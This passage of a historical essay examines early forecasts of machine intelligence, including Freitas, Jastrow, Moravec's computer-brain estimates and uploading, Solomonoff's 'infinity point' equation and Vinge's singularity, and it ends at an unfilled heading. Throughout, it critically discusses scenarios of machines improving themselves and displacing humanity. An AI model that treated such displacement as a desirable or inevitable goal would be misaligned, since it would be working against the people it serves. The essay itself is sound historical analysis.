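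In participative evolution, an intelligent computer takes over the design work. Freitas guessed that this would be another hundred times faster, or one to ten million times as fast as biological evolution. He reasoned that the total memory of the world's computers had grown about ten-billionfold within a century, while animal brains had taken around a billion years to grow by as much.

This estimate has three faults. People had designed nearly all of those computers, so the figures describe directed evolution, not the kind Freitas was trying to measure. He also compared the memory of every computer on Earth with the capacity of a single brain, but buying a thousand identical computers multiplies the total memory by a thousand without evolving a better machine. Finally, Freitas expected participative evolution to accelerate as the designers improved, and a fixed ratio cannot describe a process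 that keeps speeding up.

His remaining kind, natural evolution, has no designer, and he thought it would be the slowest. His example came from Poul Anderson's story "Epilogue", in which war sterilises the Earth and leaves behind self-reproducing rafts that mine the sea. Radiation damages the templates the rafts use to copy themselves. Most of the faulty copies sink, but some stop returning to shore, where no one is left to unload them, and one begins taking its metal from other rafts. Three billion years later the planet is full of machine life. This adds an ecology to Marshall's idea of 1867, and "evolution" here has its strict Darwinian meaning.

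Freitas thought some intelligent species might not follow this path, because they had taboos against machines, too few minerals, or slaves who reduced the need for machinery. He repeats a tale that the Roman emperor Vespasian bought a device that would have made construction cheaper, then had it destroyed. But Freitas thought that for many species, perhaps including humans, James Wesley's prediction might come true: "Machines will make carbon-based life extinct." Wesley reasoned that machines obey the same evolutionary laws as living things and compete with them. This argument would be strong in Anderson's world, but it was weak in the 1970s, when machines reproduced only if people built more of them.

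### Jastrow's two timescales

In his 1978 *Time* essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, Robert Jastrow, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, compared the growth of computers with that of brains. He wrote that computer power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946, while the human brain had not changed in overall size for 100,000 years and a skull of fixed size had limited room for more wiring. He counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to chips, and expected a fifth in the 1980s. He expected the sixth, in the 1990s, to begin to match the human brain in compactness and reasoning power.

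The growth rate is evidence, but predicting a date also requires an estimate of how far computers still had to go. At tenfold every eight years, a computer of 1994 would be a hundred times as powerful as one of 1978. Jastrow's forecast therefore implies that the computers of 1978 already had about a hundredth of the brain's power, but the essay includes no measurement to support this. In 1999 Clarke admitted that a machine with anything like the abilities of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had proved far harder to create than the enthusiasts had imagined. When he was working on the film in the 1960s, 1992 had seemed a reasonable date for such a machine.

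Jastrow also predicted that within about fifteen years people would see the computer as "an emergent form of life". Part of his case depended on how he described programs. Arthur Samuel had two IBM computers learn draughts by playing each other, and they learned slowly until he made them search more moves ahead whenever they were losing. Jastrow called this programming in "the will to win", but a rule for searching further is very different from the drives of a living animal.

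Jastrow expected that once computers matched people, the two would become partners. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, thought this might become a permanent union of two species, in which people supplied electricity and spare parts and computers managed a world that had become too complex for people. Jastrow replied that the partnership would "not last very long". He expected a new and more intelligent species, probably made of silicon, to arise out of humanity, and joked that only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would insist on flesh and blood.

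Jastrow then wrote that, judging by the history of life, the new species would take about a million years to evolve, or 125,000 of his eight-year periods. If computers kept growing at the rate he had given, they would need far less time. But if the new species had to evolve at the pace of earlier ones, the growth of computers would be little help in predicting when it would arrive. Jastrow used the fast timescale to show that people would soon have equals and the slow one to place their successors in the history of life, but he never explained how to reconcile the two.

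The slow timescale led Jastrow to consider life around other stars. He believed that most planets were billions of years older than Earth and that any life on them must therefore have passed this stage long ago. Earth's television broadcasts had already reached about fifty stars like the Sun, and he expected replies within fifteen or twenty years, perhaps from something like the robot R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. No reply had come by 1998. Jastrow looked forward to meeting such beings, and his essay lacks the dread of the 1966 passage on national rivalry.

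### A palaeontologist's reply

Jastrow expanded the argument in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981). He saw size as the main obstacle to a thinking machine. A vacuum-tube computer would have had to be several times larger than New York to match even an australopithecine, an early relative of humans with a much smaller brain, but chips were removing that obstacle. Jastrow wondered whether a person might then transfer a lifetime of experience into a machine and become immortal, and whether silicon might be the mature form of intelligent life in the universe.

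Jastrow's book presented the whole history of life as progress towards greater intelligence, which computers would complete. A reviewer rejected this argument, objecting that for most of that history there were only bacteria and blue-green algae, which hardly changed in appearance, and that Jastrow had to call this "invisible progress". The reviewer added that even if life had progressed in one direction, nothing would follow about the future of computers, because computers do not breed. The reviewer rejected the rest of the book too, except for one part of fewer than thirty pages, which seemed provocative and possibly right in outline. On this point, the reviewer thought that a large enough increase in the number of circuits and connections might well produce insight, just as steady heating eventually makes water boil.

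The review compares Jastrow's scheme to that of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was heading for an "Omega Point". Teilhard imagined human minds converging into a collective consciousness, so in his account humanity's successor is a more unified humanity. Both men believed that evolution had a direction, but they disagreed about whether it led to people or to machines, which cannot be determined from the fossil record.

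The reviewer preferred to see intelligent machines as a sharp break in the Earth's history. The historian Bruce Mazlish had suggested in 1967 that computers would be a fourth blow to human pride, after those from Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, because they would show that human mental powers are not unique. Each blow had also revealed a connection that people had missed, and this one would reveal their connection with machines. The reviewer liked the idea of humanity becoming more deeply embedded in nature, but remarked that things embedded too deeply can end up as fossils.

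## How did Hans Moravec make cultural evolution the route to machine heirs?

As a graduate student at Stanford, Hans Moravec reasoned that people hand on languages, skills and designs as well as genes, and that a machine can receive those without having parents. This answered an objection that Robert Jastrow's reviewer raised several years later, that computers do not breed, so no one could tell from the history of life where they were heading.

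Moravec came to the idea through his frustration with slow computers. He was programming a vehicle to steer past obstacles using a television camera, and the computer took several minutes to process each picture. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he argued that AI had made disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. He called culture a fast new form of evolution in that essay but didn't predict that machines would replace humans. Two months later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), he predicted that a descendant of human culture, "but not our genes", would inherit the universe.

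### Two kinds of inheritance

In his 1976 essays, Moravec described DNA as the older medium in which complex behaviour can build up, and learning as a much newer one. He thought genetic and cultural evolution were essentially alike, since both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines. He considered cultural evolution faster, partly because people can foresee how a simple trial will turn out. It also improves communication and increases wealth, which allow more experiments.

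Moravec made the argument most plainly in *The Universal Robot* (1991), where he described two forms of human heredity. One is carried by DNA, and the other passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. Culture has so far depended on living people to read and use what is recorded, but a fully intelligent robot would end that dependence. In *Mind Children*, Moravec specified that machines must be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, leaving human DNA "out of a job".

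This answers the objection about breeding fairly well. A robot factory that works from stored designs and alters them has both inheritance and variation, even though no robot gives birth. But the argument shows only that culture could continue without people. Moravec needed a separate argument, about competition, to show that people would lose out.

It is also unclear how much of human culture the machines would keep. A company that builds mining robots has good reason to copy engineering knowledge into them, but not lullabies. Moravec wrote in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES* (1977) that a machine society could take along everything people consider important, and for its own benefit "probably should". A year later he wrote that it "will certainly" do so, but gave no new reason.

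### Clay and genetic takeover

Moravec later found a precedent in the Scottish chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's proposal that the first living things were clay crystals. Moravec made the comparison the theme of *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1987), a paper at a 1987 workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos, and returned to it in the opening pages of *Mind Children*.

Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of writings about the theory, includes a clear account by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Clay crystals grow from a solution and break, and each piece can grow again. If the pieces keep the crystal's pattern of faults, and some patterns help crystals grow or stay in place, clay would evolve by natural selection. Organic molecules stick to clay, and some may have helped it grow, so the clay that attracted them would have spread. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, might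 have begun as such a helper. Once these molecules could reproduce on their own, they no longer needed the clay, and they stored information far more efficiently.

This is what Cairns-Smith called a genetic takeover. *The Origin of Life* describes the stage that makes it possible, when one organism contains more than one kind of heritable material. Moravec thought human beings had reached that stage. The comparison works well in one respect, because the new heritable material helps the old at first. Tools and medicine keep people alive and let them raise more children, so human genes have so far benefited greatly from culture.

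The clay theory is weak. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry rejected it because nobody had convincingly shown that crystals pass on their faults. *Organisms may have originally been based on an entirely different principle* adds that it is hard to imagine how life could have moved from storing information in crystal faults to storing it in nucleic acids. If these objections are right, Moravec loses his precedent for a takeover, but one could still happen. The physicist Paul Davies, whom Tyler also quotes, thought the evidence for the clay theory was very thin but the principle of takeover was sound.

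Moravec's conclusion didn't depend on Cairns-Smith's theory that life began with clay. His 1970s chart of evolution starts life from amino acids and tiny spheres of protein, and he was already predicting then that culture would outlive human genes. The comparison with DNA replacing clay is also less comforting than he made it sound. He expected machines to keep a record of human genes, at least in their libraries, but Richard Dawkins, discussing Cairns-Smith in *The Selfish Gene*, pointed out that if DNA did displace an earlier replicator, no trace of that replicator remains in living things.

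### How much computer is a brain?

To predict when machines could carry culture by themselves, Moravec had to compare computers with brains. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), he measured both by how many different states they could reach in a given time. If a device can move to any of N equally likely next states, and the move takes t seconds, then:

compute power = log₂ N ÷ t, in bits per second

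A rock scores zero because its next state is entirely predictable. For comparison, Moravec used the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. Every millionth of a second, it executed one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast temporary stores) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per instruction, and so 27 million bits per second. He reduced this to about 10 million, mainly because different sequences of instructions often produce the same result.

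Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. It therefore has 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states every thousandth of a second, which is 40 billion bits, or 4×10¹³ bits per second. The ratio is about four million, but he called it a million, which is close enough for an estimate this rough.

This measure is flawed because it counts all possible changes, whether or not they are useful. Forty billion coins, each tossed a thousand times a second, would score the same as a brain. Moravec argued that he was comparing the raw material available to evolution, which could try any wiring of the neurons, with that available to a programmer, who could try any program. That's a reasonable way to compare the potential complexity of brains and computers, but it doesn't show how much complexity a mind needs.

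He also checked his estimate against eyesight, which is better evidence because it compares two things doing the same job. The retina picks out edges and movement, and programs could do the same for a television picture. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex does as much work for its size as the retina, and estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each covering a whole image. A computer needed about two minutes for one such operation. He concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow to see like a person. Since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, this seemed to confirm his figure of a million for the whole brain.

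But the 1978 essay mistakenly converts 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million, and the correct figure makes computers over a million times too slow for vision alone. In 1976 Moravec had correctly calculated a factor of 1.6 million, then divided it by about ten, explaining that a program needn't apply every operation to every part of a picture. The two methods therefore agree only if one accepts that reduction. A tenfold error hardly affects his dates, though, because he had found that computing became ten times cheaper every five years.

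Moravec also used that rate to estimate the cost of matching a brain. The biggest scientific computers cost $10 million each and were more than 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. It would take 10,000 of them, at a total cost of $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". Twenty years of falling prices would make the same power 10,000 times cheaper, bringing it to $10 million by about 1998.

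### McCarthy's objection

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, was not persuaded that the problem was a lack of processing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much. He thought existing computers might achieve it if somebody programmed them well enough.

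McCarthy's best point was that if computers lacked only speed, Moravec should already have been able to demonstrate a machine that could see, though very slowly. By Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's newer computer could fully process an image in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, and he had already used far more computer time than that.

Moravec's essays contain a partial reply, which is that fast computers help people discover programs as well as run them. Programmers find a good method by trying many bad ones, and they can't try many when each trial takes hours. Much of the later progress in AI came from enormous increases in computing power, though it also needed methods that nobody had in 1976. But if people still have to discover the program after the hardware arrives, a chart of falling prices can't be used to predict when a machine will have a mind, only when the hardware will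 be available.

### The revised dates

Moravec repeated the calculation more carefully for *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). He later explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that he took the billion operations a second needed to do the retina's work and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave ten trillion for the whole brain. This was ten times his earlier target of a million PDP-10s, which equaled about one trillion. His estimate rose tenfold again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), where he scaled up by volume instead.

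| Forecast made in | Power needed | Price and date of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about a million PDP-10s | $1 million by about 1986 |
| 1978 | about a million PDP-10s | $10 million by about 1998 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | $10 million before 2010, $1,000 by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion operations a second | about $1,000 in the 2020s |

Moravec's forecasts are best compared for machines of the same price. Between 1978 and 1988, his predicted date for a $10 million machine moved back by about a decade. (He later remembered the 1988 price for a personal computer as $10,000, not $1,000.) In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he recalled one difficulty. Computing was getting cheaper, but AI researchers were moving from shared mainframes to smaller machines of their own, so the computers they used were becoming less powerful. His price curve described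 how much computing power money could buy, but nobody was offering to spend billions on a single artificial mind.

After reading the manuscript, McCarthy complained in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) of wishful thinking about the tiny computers of the future. But Moravec's price forecast proved too cautious. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. Moravec had estimated in 1988 that this speed was enough for a human mind, but nobody knew how to program one.

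### A clock made of animals

Moravec's 1978 essay also predicted when intelligent machines would arrive by comparing the pace of engineering with that of biological evolution, without considering prices. He reckoned that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach dim-witted vertebrates, and 300 million more to produce people. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and, in his view, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Each 300 million years of evolution corresponded to thirty years of engineering, so truly intelligent machines should arrive by 2010. Twenty years later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he still used the same ratio, writing that computer capacity had grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems.

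The dates line up because Moravec chose which machines to match with which stages of evolution. In 1978 he placed the machines of 1980 level with early vertebrates. In 1991 he compared the best robots with insects and other simple invertebrates, which ranked them at least one stage below the machines of 1980. In his clock, Moravec also used the length of a stage to measure its difficulty, the same mistake Good made in his argument about the lizard.

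Moravec made better use of biology when he asked how often intelligence had evolved. The octopus and human lineages separated before either had a brain. Yet he described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, goes back and forth many times between probing the bowl and resting in its lair, and eventually pulls out the cork. Crows, whose forebrains differ greatly from those of mammals, can recognise up to seven objects without counting, whereas people manage three or four. If such distantly related animals became intelligent separately, intelligence probably doesn't depend on one improbable accident. This is a good reason to think engineers can build it, but it isn't evidence that they would do so by 2010. Moravec also admitted that only one species had developed technology, which his machines would have to inherit along with intelligence.

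### Why not stop?

Moravec asked why a sane person who believed these forecasts wouldn't want to delay what they predicted. He answered that societies are "as surely subject to evolutionary pressures as biological organisms". A society that automates becomes richer, survives hard times better and expands faster in good ones. If the United States stopped developing technology, it would fall behind the Soviet Union militarily or its trading partners industrially, and the ideals that led it to stop would then matter about as much to the world as those of a small religious cult.

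Samuel Butler's mill owners had faced the same pressure, but Moravec extended it to space, where people need air, gravity and shielding from radiation. Suppose two settlements start out the same size. One is run mostly by people and doubles every ten years, while the other has far more machines and doubles every five. After fifty years the first has grown 32-fold and the second 1,024-fold, so the first makes up only 3 per cent of the total. After a century its share is 0.1 per cent, even though it is about a thousand times its original size. Moravec wrote that humans wouldn't necessarily become fewer, only that machines would multiply faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero.

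The competition Moravec described pushes people to the margins without killing them. For it to cause extinction, the machines would also have to need the same materials or space as people. Moravec wrote that intelligent machines would occupy humanity's ecological niche, but he also expected them to expand mostly where people can't live. He took for granted that societies compete in the way that organisms do.

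Moravec also had a reply to those who hoped that the whole human race might agree to stop building intelligent machines. He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive, or the Sun would explode, and only a large and capable civilisation could survive. This is a good argument for becoming more capable eventually, but most of these disasters are rare on any human timescale, so waiting another century to build the machines would add little to the risk from asteroids or the Sun. The argument also works only for someone who regards the machines as a continuation of humanity, because otherwise people would still disappear, replaced by machines instead of killed by a disaster.

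### Joining the faster inheritance

Moravec thought that people who didn't want machines to leave them behind needed a way to change as quickly as machines do. He considered redesigning human genes, but thought this would amount to building robots out of protein, which is a poor material outside a narrow range of temperatures. Moving a living brain into a manufactured body, as Bernal had proposed, would leave the brain as limited as before.

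Moravec proposed turning the mind into a program by having a robot surgeon copy and remove a conscious patient's brain bit by bit. In his 1970s versions of this scenario, the surgeon works on clumps of about a hundred neurons, and the patient presses a button to switch between each clump and the program that imitates it. The surgeon removes the neurons only if the patient notices no difference.

*Mind Children* includes a gentler method, which Brad Leithauser quotes in a New Yorker review, *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989). A computer monitors the nerves connecting the two halves of the brain and learns to imitate their signals. It gradually adds its own messages, and takes over the brain's functions as they are lost with age.

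The patient's new mind could run a thousand times faster, keep spare copies in case of accident, travel by laser and exchange memories with other minds. In terms of Moravec's larger argument, the operation moves a person from slow genetic inheritance to fast cultural inheritance. Everything the patient has learned, which would have died with the body, could be copied and improved.

Pressing the button can reveal a faulty program, but it can't show that a perfect one preserves the person. If the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, the patient will report no change, whatever has happened to the patient's experience. Leithauser thought Moravec was unwise to pass over the question of whether machines can duplicate everything in a human mind, since so much else in the book depends on it. He also suggested that the day "man makes himself immortal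 he makes himself extinct", because so much of human life and art depends on the knowledge of death.

Moravec's own account supports Leithauser. He thought that people who could swap memories would keep replacing their own skills with better ones from others, until they remembered mostly other people's experiences and individuals merged into a shared mind. In 1976 he described the operation as a way to keep "our essential humanness, at least temporarily until we think of something better". The escape therefore has much the same result as being replaced, except that people accept it willingly.

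### Slow robots and fast successors

By 1991 Moravec had a timetable for the machines, with four generations of about ten years each. He illustrated it with a robot cooking beef Stroganoff in a small kitchen. The first generation, from 2000 to 2010, would have roughly the brain power of a reptile and follow fixed programs. If such a robot banged its elbow on a cabinet, its owner would have to find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer to correct the program. A robot of the 2010s would gradually learn to use its other arm, because each collision would make its program less likely to choose the same movement. A robot of the 2020s would rehearse the recipe in a simulated kitchen before cooking it. Robots of the 2030s would be able to reason about what they were doing.

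The last step is less gradual than it appears in the timetable. Moravec had noticed that computers were much better at reasoning than at seeing or moving. By 1991 two computers at his university could play chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable. He attributed this to evolution, which had improved animals' eyes and limbs over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought over perhaps a hundred thousand. He expected reasoning programs to far exceed human ability by the time robots could perceive the world as people do. The first robot to match a person in everything would therefore already be far better at some things, even if no machine had ever redesigned itself.

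Moravec also expected machines to improve themselves. In his 1970s essays, cheap machines work as programmers and engineers, and each generation they design is cleverer and cheaper than the last. This feedback has no clear starting point, since by 1978 engineers already used computers to help design every new integrated circuit. But Moravec expected it to become much stronger once machines could do the research themselves, which his later timetable placed around 2050. He allowed forty years for robots to progress from the level of reptiles to that of people, but gave no figure for what came next. In 1978 he had written only that the machines would leave humanity behind "in a figurative cloud of dust".

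## How fast and how sudden did the early writers expect the change to be?

Most writers who saw machines as a stage in evolution expected the change to take a long time to arrive. Most who thought machines would design their own successors expected a short final phase, though several expected a long approach before it. Two authors from the end of the period wrote the most about that final phase. Ray Solomonoff, who had worked since the 1950s on getting machines to learn from examples, gave an equation for it in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, described how it might look to people living through it.

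In the table, "unstated" means that the author gave neither a figure nor a clear description.

| Author | Arrival date | Pace before it | From human level to far beyond | Time to displace humans | Source of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Unstated ("in the course of ages") | Fast beside animals, slow in human terms | Unstated | Ten thousand years or more, in *Erewhon* | People choosing better machines |
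| Campbell | By 2500, in fiction | Centuries of steady work | Decades without a leap, then days | Centuries of human decline, ended by aliens | Machine self-design |
| Bernal | Unstated | Probably centuries | Unstated | Gradual, perhaps millennia | Surgery and science, later run by altered people |
| Turing | Unstated | Unstated | "Not long" | Unstated ("at some stage") | Machines that never die and learn from one another |
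| Good | 1978, or at least by 2000 | Dependent on funding | Explosive, but no figure | Unstated | Machine self-design |
| Jastrow | 1990s | Computer power grows tenfold every eight years | "Not very long" as partners, yet a million years for a new species | Unstated | Engineers building better hardware |
| Moravec | About 2010, later the 2030s | Steadily cheaper computing | Fast, but no figure | Unstated | Cheaper computing, then machine self-design |
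| Solomonoff | Probably mid-1990s to early 2020s | Cost of computing halves every four years | About twenty years | Unstated | Machines joining computer research |
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Decades of visible automation | Faster than any earlier technical revolution | Perhaps days or months | Superhuman minds creating better ones |

Most of the differences in expected pace come from who improves the machines. In Butler's account people do, so machines can advance only as fast as people invent and choose. He could still be confident about the outcome without giving a date, because he needed only machines to advance faster than people. The writer in *Erewhon* wonders whether children might one day learn the differential calculus from their mothers and nurses, as they now learn to speak. He thinks this improbable, and doubts that people can make any advance to match that of the machines. Even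 a small difference in speed is enough if the world may last another twenty million years.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal imagined altered people directing further alterations, but he expected humanity to split in two "almost imperceptibly". He also allowed that mankind might settle into a stable state and stay there for millennia. Turing, by contrast, expected machines to pull ahead quickly even without redesigning themselves.

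Campbell, Moravec and Jastrow each predicted both a slow stretch and a fast one, so neither "gradual" nor "sudden" fully describes any of their forecasts.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Only Solomonoff worked out how long the final phase should last. He first divided the history of AI into seven milestones, one of them already past:

- **A:** the Dartmouth Summer Study Group of 1956, from which he dated the modern phase of AI.
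- **B:** a general theory of problem solving, including the kind that people call creative or insightful. He thought anything from 1 to 50 years possible and 2 to 25 much more likely, which means 1987 to 2010.
- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in a usable form. C and D might both arrive five or ten years after B.
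- **E:** a machine with roughly human ability to solve problems in the fields it was designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. This would take only a few years more.
- **F:** a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community, perhaps ten years after E.
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity, about eleven years later.

Solomonoff regarded B as the bottleneck because too few people were working on general theory. The commercial success of expert systems, programs that hold many facts about one field, was drawing bright graduate students away from it. Japan was then planning to put many expert systems into one very fast computer. Solomonoff thought this might produce something that looked like E, but that it would have serious limits if, as many suspected, the unconscious mind works differently from the conscious mind, which is the only part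 expert systems imitate.

Nobody had come close to C either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their early program, the General Problem Solver, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields, but Lenat couldn't get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself. So the dates for the early milestones are one man's judgement about research that had hardly started, and the wide range he gave for B is the most believable part of them.

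The step from E to F requires no new idea. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but its owners could cheaply copy its memory into the next one. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative people were behind the advance of computing, so ten thousand copies of one machine would roughly equal them. His explosion begins with more machines of the same kind, whereas Good had expected one because each machine would be cleverer than the last.

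### The equation and its infinity point

Those machines would be computer scientists, who make computing cheaper, so the same money would buy more machines. Solomonoff wrote this loop as two equations. In them, *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Time in years is *t*, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists.

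dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

According to the upper equation, the community grows by the money spent multiplied by what the money buys. The lower one makes the percentage rate at which computing improves proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of size 1 would double the power per dollar every four years, the rate he saw around him, which gives A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733. Together the two equations give:

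dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes growth faster than exponential. In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to size, so every doubling takes the same time. Here, once *c* is large, the rate is proportional to the square of the size, so a community twice as large doubles in half the time. This is hyperbolic growth, as in the version of Good's argument where every redesign is equally hard. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and Solomonoff called the end of that period the "infinity point".

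He measured *R* by what it would buy at the starting price. If R = 1, one year's spending buys machines equal to the entire human community, and he calculated that the infinity point would come after 4.62 years. If R = 0.1 it would take 11.11 years, and if R = 0.01 it would take 21.51. (The exact solutions are about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) A budget a hundred times smaller delays the infinity point by only about seventeen years, because the money mainly gets the process started and most of the later growth comes from falling prices.

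To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold by 2025, and ten thousand such machines would then cost 100 million dollars instead of 100 billion. Each year, a budget of ten million dollars would buy a tenth of them. This corresponds to R = 0.1, which would put the infinity point at about 2036.

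The next table works through this case. The right-hand column shows the roughly exponential growth that the same budget gives if the machines do other work and computing keeps getting cheaper at the old rate.

| Years after the start | Size of community if machines help make computing cheaper | Size if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
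| 10.9 | 118 | 4.2 |
| 30 | (beyond the infinity point) | 105 |

For four years the two columns are almost the same, so someone measuring the growth in that period, with ordinary errors, could not tell which path it was on. The community doubles in size after 5.3 years, again after another 2.8, and again after another 1.4. It passes a hundred times its original size six weeks before the infinity point, and a million times six minutes before it.

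### What would stop it

Solomonoff did not believe the six-minute figure. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He claimed only that hundredfold growth in those eleven years, his Milestone G, seemed very likely.

He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming for "several more orders of magnitude". Beyond those, he wrote, there was only a faith based on past performance.

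His equation depends heavily on that faith. For the community to grow a hundredfold in the case above, computing has to become nearly nine thousand times cheaper within eleven years, after a thousandfold fall in price over the previous forty, for a total fall of almost seven orders of magnitude from 1985. By the time the community is a hundred times its original size, the price of computing is halving every two weeks. The equation also includes no time for building the computers.

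Solomonoff's way of linking research to progress is also a problem. In his equation, each halving of the price takes four years of work by a community of the original size, no matter how many halvings have come before. He was assuming, as Good had without saying so, that improvement never gets harder. His own history counts against this. He described one rate of improvement as lasting from vacuum tubes to the chips of 1985, but the number of computer scientists grew greatly over that period. If progress rose in proportion to their number, the halving time should already have been getting much shorter. His figures were too rough for this to be a refutation.

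In an afterthought, he made two corrections with opposite effects. He might have underestimated the cost of a machine with human capacity by a factor of three to ten. At his rate, a factor of ten would delay everything by about thirteen years. But he had probably overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the community, by at least as much. Human scientists can share their ideas only through speech and writing, which carry very little information, whereas all the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to each other. A machine with *n* times the capacity might therefore do far more than *n* times the work. This is plausible, but von Neumann's warning about balance applies here too, because connecting the parts of a large machine well is difficult engineering.

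### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. A date at which a formula reaches infinity is a singularity in this sense, but Solomonoff didn't use the word for his infinity point. The word had entered the discussion twice, with different meanings.

The older meaning of "singularity" is about acceleration. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. To them, humanity seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it gives no date and does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, he reported von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose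 interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things.

It isn't much to build a forecast on, and von Neumann's record of predictions was mixed. Ulam said that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly correct. But after the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and it never came.

Vinge gave the word "singularity" its other meaning, the failure of prediction. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and published a short piece about it in *Omni* in January 1983. He describes the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that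 history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already haunted some science fiction writers. Anyone setting a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, Vinge explained how his idea differed from von Neumann's. Both men thought the future would become unknowable, but von Neumann attributed this to technological progress in general, while Vinge attributed it to the creation of something smarter than people. He reasoned that people could not foresee new ideas once those ideas no longer came from people.

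Solomonoff expected growth steep enough to break his equation, yet he thought it would make the future easier to predict, because machines at Milestone G would have better models of society than people do and far more computing power to run them. He admitted that some limits would remain. A public prediction can change what people do and may turn out false as a result, in which case there might be no correct public prediction. Or several predictions might each come true if announced, one in which many people are hurt and another in which nobody is. The machine would then need ethical guidelines for choosing between them, or a human intermediary to decide which to publish.

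Unpredictability also doesn't require acceleration, since a single machine far cleverer than any person would be hard to predict even if it never improved again. But Vinge's comparison to a black hole overstates the difficulty. Someone playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can easily predict that the champion will win. Vinge himself went on to make several predictions about what would follow the singularity.

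Solomonoff worried more about whether people could keep up. He listed the main innovations of the previous hundred years, among them relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers. Each might take a person years to understand, and a scientific community a hundred times larger could produce as many in a single year. He pointed out that people had had decades to decide what to do with nuclear energy and had not done well. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology in terms people could follow, and thought people would be foolish to use any that the machines could not explain. His essay leaves the decisions to people, so the table has no displacement time for him.

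### A novel with the crucial years missing

Vinge wrote about a singularity without describing it in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). A few hundred people pass through the twenty-third century inside fields that stop time, and when they come out, everyone else is gone. Some of the survivors think that aliens or a war wiped out humanity, and others think that it changed into something beyond their understanding. They have only ruins as evidence, and the novel leaves the question open.

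The survivors entered the fields at different dates, and the last to enter own equipment far more advanced than anything available to those who entered only a few years earlier. The novel therefore contains both meanings of the word, since the equipment shows the acceleration and the gap in everybody's knowledge stands for the failure of prediction. It also has the delay that Vinge's *Omni* piece said such a story would need, because in the preceding book, *The Peace War*, a world government suppresses advanced technology for decades.

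### The essay of 1993

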